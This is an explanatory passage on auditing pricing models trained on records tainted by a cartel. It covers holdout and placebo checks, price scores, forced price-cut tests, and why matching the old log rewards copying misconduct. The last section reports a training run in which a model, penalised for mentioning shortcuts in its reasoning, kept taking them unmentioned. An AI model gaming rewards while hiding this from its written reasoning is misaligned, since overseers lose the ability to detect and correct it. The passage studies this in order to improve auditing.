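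The auditor can also keep some clean records out of the fitting and check how well the method predicts each one. The placebo test measures only an average, so this check can catch errors it misses. If a method's predictions are 3 too high at low costs and 3 too low at high costs, the errors could cancel out in the average, but a plot of the individual errors against cost would show the pattern.

The test result depends on which records the auditor holds back. Machine learning teams often choose them at random. Suppose the log has ten copies of each clean row, and the model predicts the price from the record with the nearest cost. If the auditor holds back a few random rows, identical rows remain in the log and the model predicts every price correctly. But if the auditor holds back all ten rows at a cost of 25, the model predicts 30 instead of 35. The second test is more relevant because the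 trainer needs targets for costs higher than any in the clean data.

### Changing the dates, comparators and controls

A method can pass both tests and still produce bad targets. Suppose the six rows are in date order, one month apart. In the clean rows, cost rises by 5 every month, so price = 10 + cost and price = 20 + 5 × month fit equally well. Both rules predict the held-back third row correctly. Their predictions differ from the fourth month on, because cost didn't rise between the third and fourth months.

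| Month | Cost | Cartel price | Target based on cost | Target based on month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25 | 44 | 35 | 40 |
| 5 | 30 | 50 | 40 | 45 |
| 6 | 35 | 56 | 45 | 50 |

If the trainer used the month instead of the cost, half of the overcharge at a cost of 30 would remain. The auditor can't tell from the clean rows which rule is right and would need other evidence, such as prices in a market where costs fell over time.

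The auditor should therefore repeat the estimate with other plausible dates, comparators and controls, and should list them before seeing the results. At a cost of 30, starting the cartel one row late gives a target of 46.5, Town A alone gives 42, Town B alone gives 38, and the single-dummy regression gives 41. The auditor shouldn't average these results, because the 46.5 comes from a known mistake and falls to 40 once the auditor removes the doubtful row from the clean set. Without better evidence about the towns, there may be no reason to prefer one to the other. A fair report might give 40 as the best estimate and 38 to 42 as the range.

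When a new control changes the target a lot, the auditor should also check whether the wrongdoer set the control's values. A cartel, for example, sets its list prices.

### How much of the overcharge is left

Once the targets have passed, the auditor can test the trained model. Studies of algorithmic collusion, including the rematching experiments, commonly score profit from 0 for competition to 1 for monopoly. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* gives the formula:

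profit score = (π − π_N) ÷ (π_M − π_N)

Here π is the average profit the sellers earned, π_N is the profit under competition and π_M is the profit that a monopoly would earn. An auditor can apply the same idea to price:

price score = (model's price − but-for price) ÷ (cartel price − but-for price)

*Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (Banerjee, 2026) makes a similar calculation for a simulated market with a competitive price of 1.4729 and a monopoly price of 1.9250. The algorithms learned to charge 1.6461 on average, which is 38.3% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. The same price is only 11.75% above the competitive one, so an auditor has to state the baseline for any percentage reported.

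When the cost in the log is 30, the but-for price of 40 scores 0 and the cartel's price of 50 scores 1. The next table shows these scores for four models, along with the profit scores they would get in the earlier two-firm market, where the competitive and monopoly prices are also 40 and 50.

| Model | Price at a cost of 30 | Price score | Profit score against a copy of itself | Profit score against an honest rival |
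|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected copy | 48.2 | 0.82 | 0.97 | −2.02 |
| One cartel record labelled clean | 46.5 | 0.65 | 0.88 | −1.27 |
| Single-dummy targets | 41 | 0.10 | 0.19 | −0.03 |
| Right targets | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third row assumes that the model reproduces its target exactly. A straight line fitted to all the single-dummy targets and clean prices gives a price of 40.9, which scores 0.09.

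Price is the better measure because the profit score depends so much on the rival. Against an honest rival, the uncorrected copy loses most of its customers and gets a profit score far below 0, even though anyone who still buys from it pays 8.2 too much. The profit score also fails when prices go above the monopoly level, as the average price did in the main simulations of *By Fair Means or Foul*. If both firms charged 60, each would earn 300, the same as under competition, so the profit score would be 0 while the price score would be 2.

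A single price score can also mislead. The uncorrected copy scores 0.56 at a cost of 25, 0.82 at 30 and 1.04 at 35, so the auditor needs to test the whole range of costs, and especially situations that resemble the tainted records. The fish recipe experiments showed that misconduct can easily go unnoticed in other situations.

Averages across customers can hide just as much. If half the customers pay 45 and the other half 35 when the cost is 30, the average score is 0. Friedrich, Pásztor and Ramponi (2024), in *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets*, describe a similar problem with firms' profit scores. Scores of 0.1 and 0.1 have the same average as −0.1 and 0.3, but in the second pair only one firm gains from high prices. Their index takes the square root of each score's size, keeps its sign, averages the results and squares the average. This gives 0.10 for the first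 pair and about 0.01 for the second. The index suits a study of collusion because it gives a lower score to outcomes in which one firm competes. An auditor concerned with customers should report the score for the worst-treated group separately, so that good treatment of one group doesn't hide overcharging of another.

A score can be no more precise than the but-for price used to calculate it. If the honest price could be anything from 38 to 42, the score for a model that charges 41 could be anything from 0.25 to −0.13. A high score also doesn't establish that anyone broke the law. *By Fair Means or Foul* points out that collusion in the economic sense is not always collusion in the legal sense.

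### Forcing a price cut

The price score measures how high prices are but not what keeps them high. Economists investigate that with a forced-deviation test, in which they make one seller cut its price and see whether the others punish it.

1. Switch off learning and let the models set prices until they settle.
2. Force one model to cut its price for one or more periods, while the others follow their usual rules.
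3. Release it and record everyone's prices and profits.
4. Compare its total profit with what it would have earned without the cut.

Suppose two models in the two-firm market both charge 50 and earn 400 each. The auditor forces one down to 43.3, where it earns 533. If the other keeps charging 50, it hasn't punished the cut. If the other lowers its price as well, the auditor has to work out what an honest seller would have done, because honest sellers respond to price cuts too. The most profitable reply to 43.3 is 41.1, which earns 370. A reply of 35 earns only 258, so a model that goes that low gives up 112 in profit and may well be punishing its rival.

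Banerjee forced 800 price cuts, using 100 pairs of trained algorithms and four high starting prices, with each seller making the cut in turn. On average, a cut raised the seller's profit by 0.042 in the first period and lowered its later profits by 0.288, so it was unprofitable overall. Banerjee also changed one seller's price for five periods. After a cut of about 0.16, the other seller lowered its price by 0.057, and after a rise of the same size, it raised its price by 0.099. Banerjee interprets this as the other seller punishing cuts and going along with rises. The profit figures are better evidence for that interpretation than the price response is, because an honest seller in the invented two-firm market would also lower its price by a third of its rival's cut, which is close to the response Banerjee measured.

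Punishment was less common in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, where only 36% of forced one-period cuts were unprofitable at the end of training. Of those, 83% remained unprofitable when the seller repeated the cut for five periods. The profitable cuts typically gained only hundredths of a percent, but the paper averages each gain over 100 periods, so an unpunished cut that raised profit by 20% for one period would count as a gain of only 0.2%. An auditor should therefore report the first period and the later ones separately, as Banerjee does.

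The timing of the cut can also matter. Friedrich and colleagues study goods with a sell-by date, such as airline tickets, where the threat of punishment weakens as departure approaches because little time remains to carry it out. A model might punish a cut made months before the flight and ignore one made the day before, so the auditor should test both.

A model can overcharge without ever punishing a rival for cutting its price. In the same paper on convergence, another learning method reached a profit score above 0.8 within about 5,000 periods by charging high prices whatever its rival did. The uncorrected copy of the log also ignores its rivals. Cost is its only input, so it will charge 48.2 however far a rival cuts, and a forced-deviation test will show no punishment. The auditor should use the test to help explain a high price score, but should never excuse the score because the test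 showed no punishment.

### Why agreement with the old log is the wrong score

Machine learning teams usually judge an imitation model by how closely it predicts logged actions that were left out of its training data. If those actions include misconduct, a model gets a better score for copying it. The next table gives the average squared error (lower is better) of two models from the six-row example.

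| Prices used for scoring | Uncorrected copy | Model with the clean rule |
|---|---|---|
| All six logged prices | 8.3 | 50.3 |
| The three clean prices | 10.1 | 0 |
| But-for targets for the three cartel rows | 74.1 | 0 |

When scored against the whole log, the honest model looks six times worse than the copy, but all of its error comes from not charging cartel prices. A bank would make the same mistake if it judged a corrected lending model by its agreement with old, biased approvals.

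This can undo good work done earlier, because teams often use the same score to decide when to stop training and which version to keep. A firm could estimate the right targets, train ten versions of a model on them, and then release the one whose prices were closest to the cartel's.

The obvious replacement is a score on clean records that were not used in training. If those records do not cover the situations that matter most, as with costs of 30 and 35 in the log, the auditor has to score the model against but-for targets. These should not be the targets used for training, because a model that had learned the single-dummy targets would score almost perfectly against those same targets. The auditor should instead use a second set, estimated from different evidence such as the nearby town's prices and kept from the trainer until the model is finished.

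The tainted records can still help with narrower checks. If honest customers paid 3 extra for overnight delivery both before and during the cartel, the auditor can check that the corrected model still includes the 3 in its prices. But it is a warning sign if the corrected model's total prices closely match the cartel's.

### When the misconduct becomes harder to see

Some models write out their reasoning before they act, but an auditor who looks for misconduct there may miss it, because training can teach a model to leave it out. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which this happened. The developers meant to penalise the model for taking shortcuts, which are ways of scoring well without doing the task properly, but they accidentally applied the penalty to its written reasoning as well. Openly discussed shortcuts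 fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

According to a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, the 61% refers to how often the model used words related to shortcuts. Signs of shortcuts in its actual solutions rose by 26%. The passage also describes a comparable run without the penalty on the model's reasoning, in which the model kept using such words about as often as before. This suggests that the penalty caused the fall.

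If shortcuts rose in line with those signs, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number that the reasoning didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46. An auditor who searched only the reasoning would have reported a large improvement even though the problem was getting worse.

This was a small run, separate from any model that Google released, and it did not involve prices. It supports only the conclusion that misconduct can become less visible without decreasing. A firm that penalised its pricing model for mentioning competitors might, by the same process, get explanations that left them out and prices that stayed at 50. Nobody appears to have tested this. However, a pricing auditor doesn't have to rely on the explanations, because a model that charges 48.2 at a cost of 30 has a price score of 0.82 whatever reason it gives.
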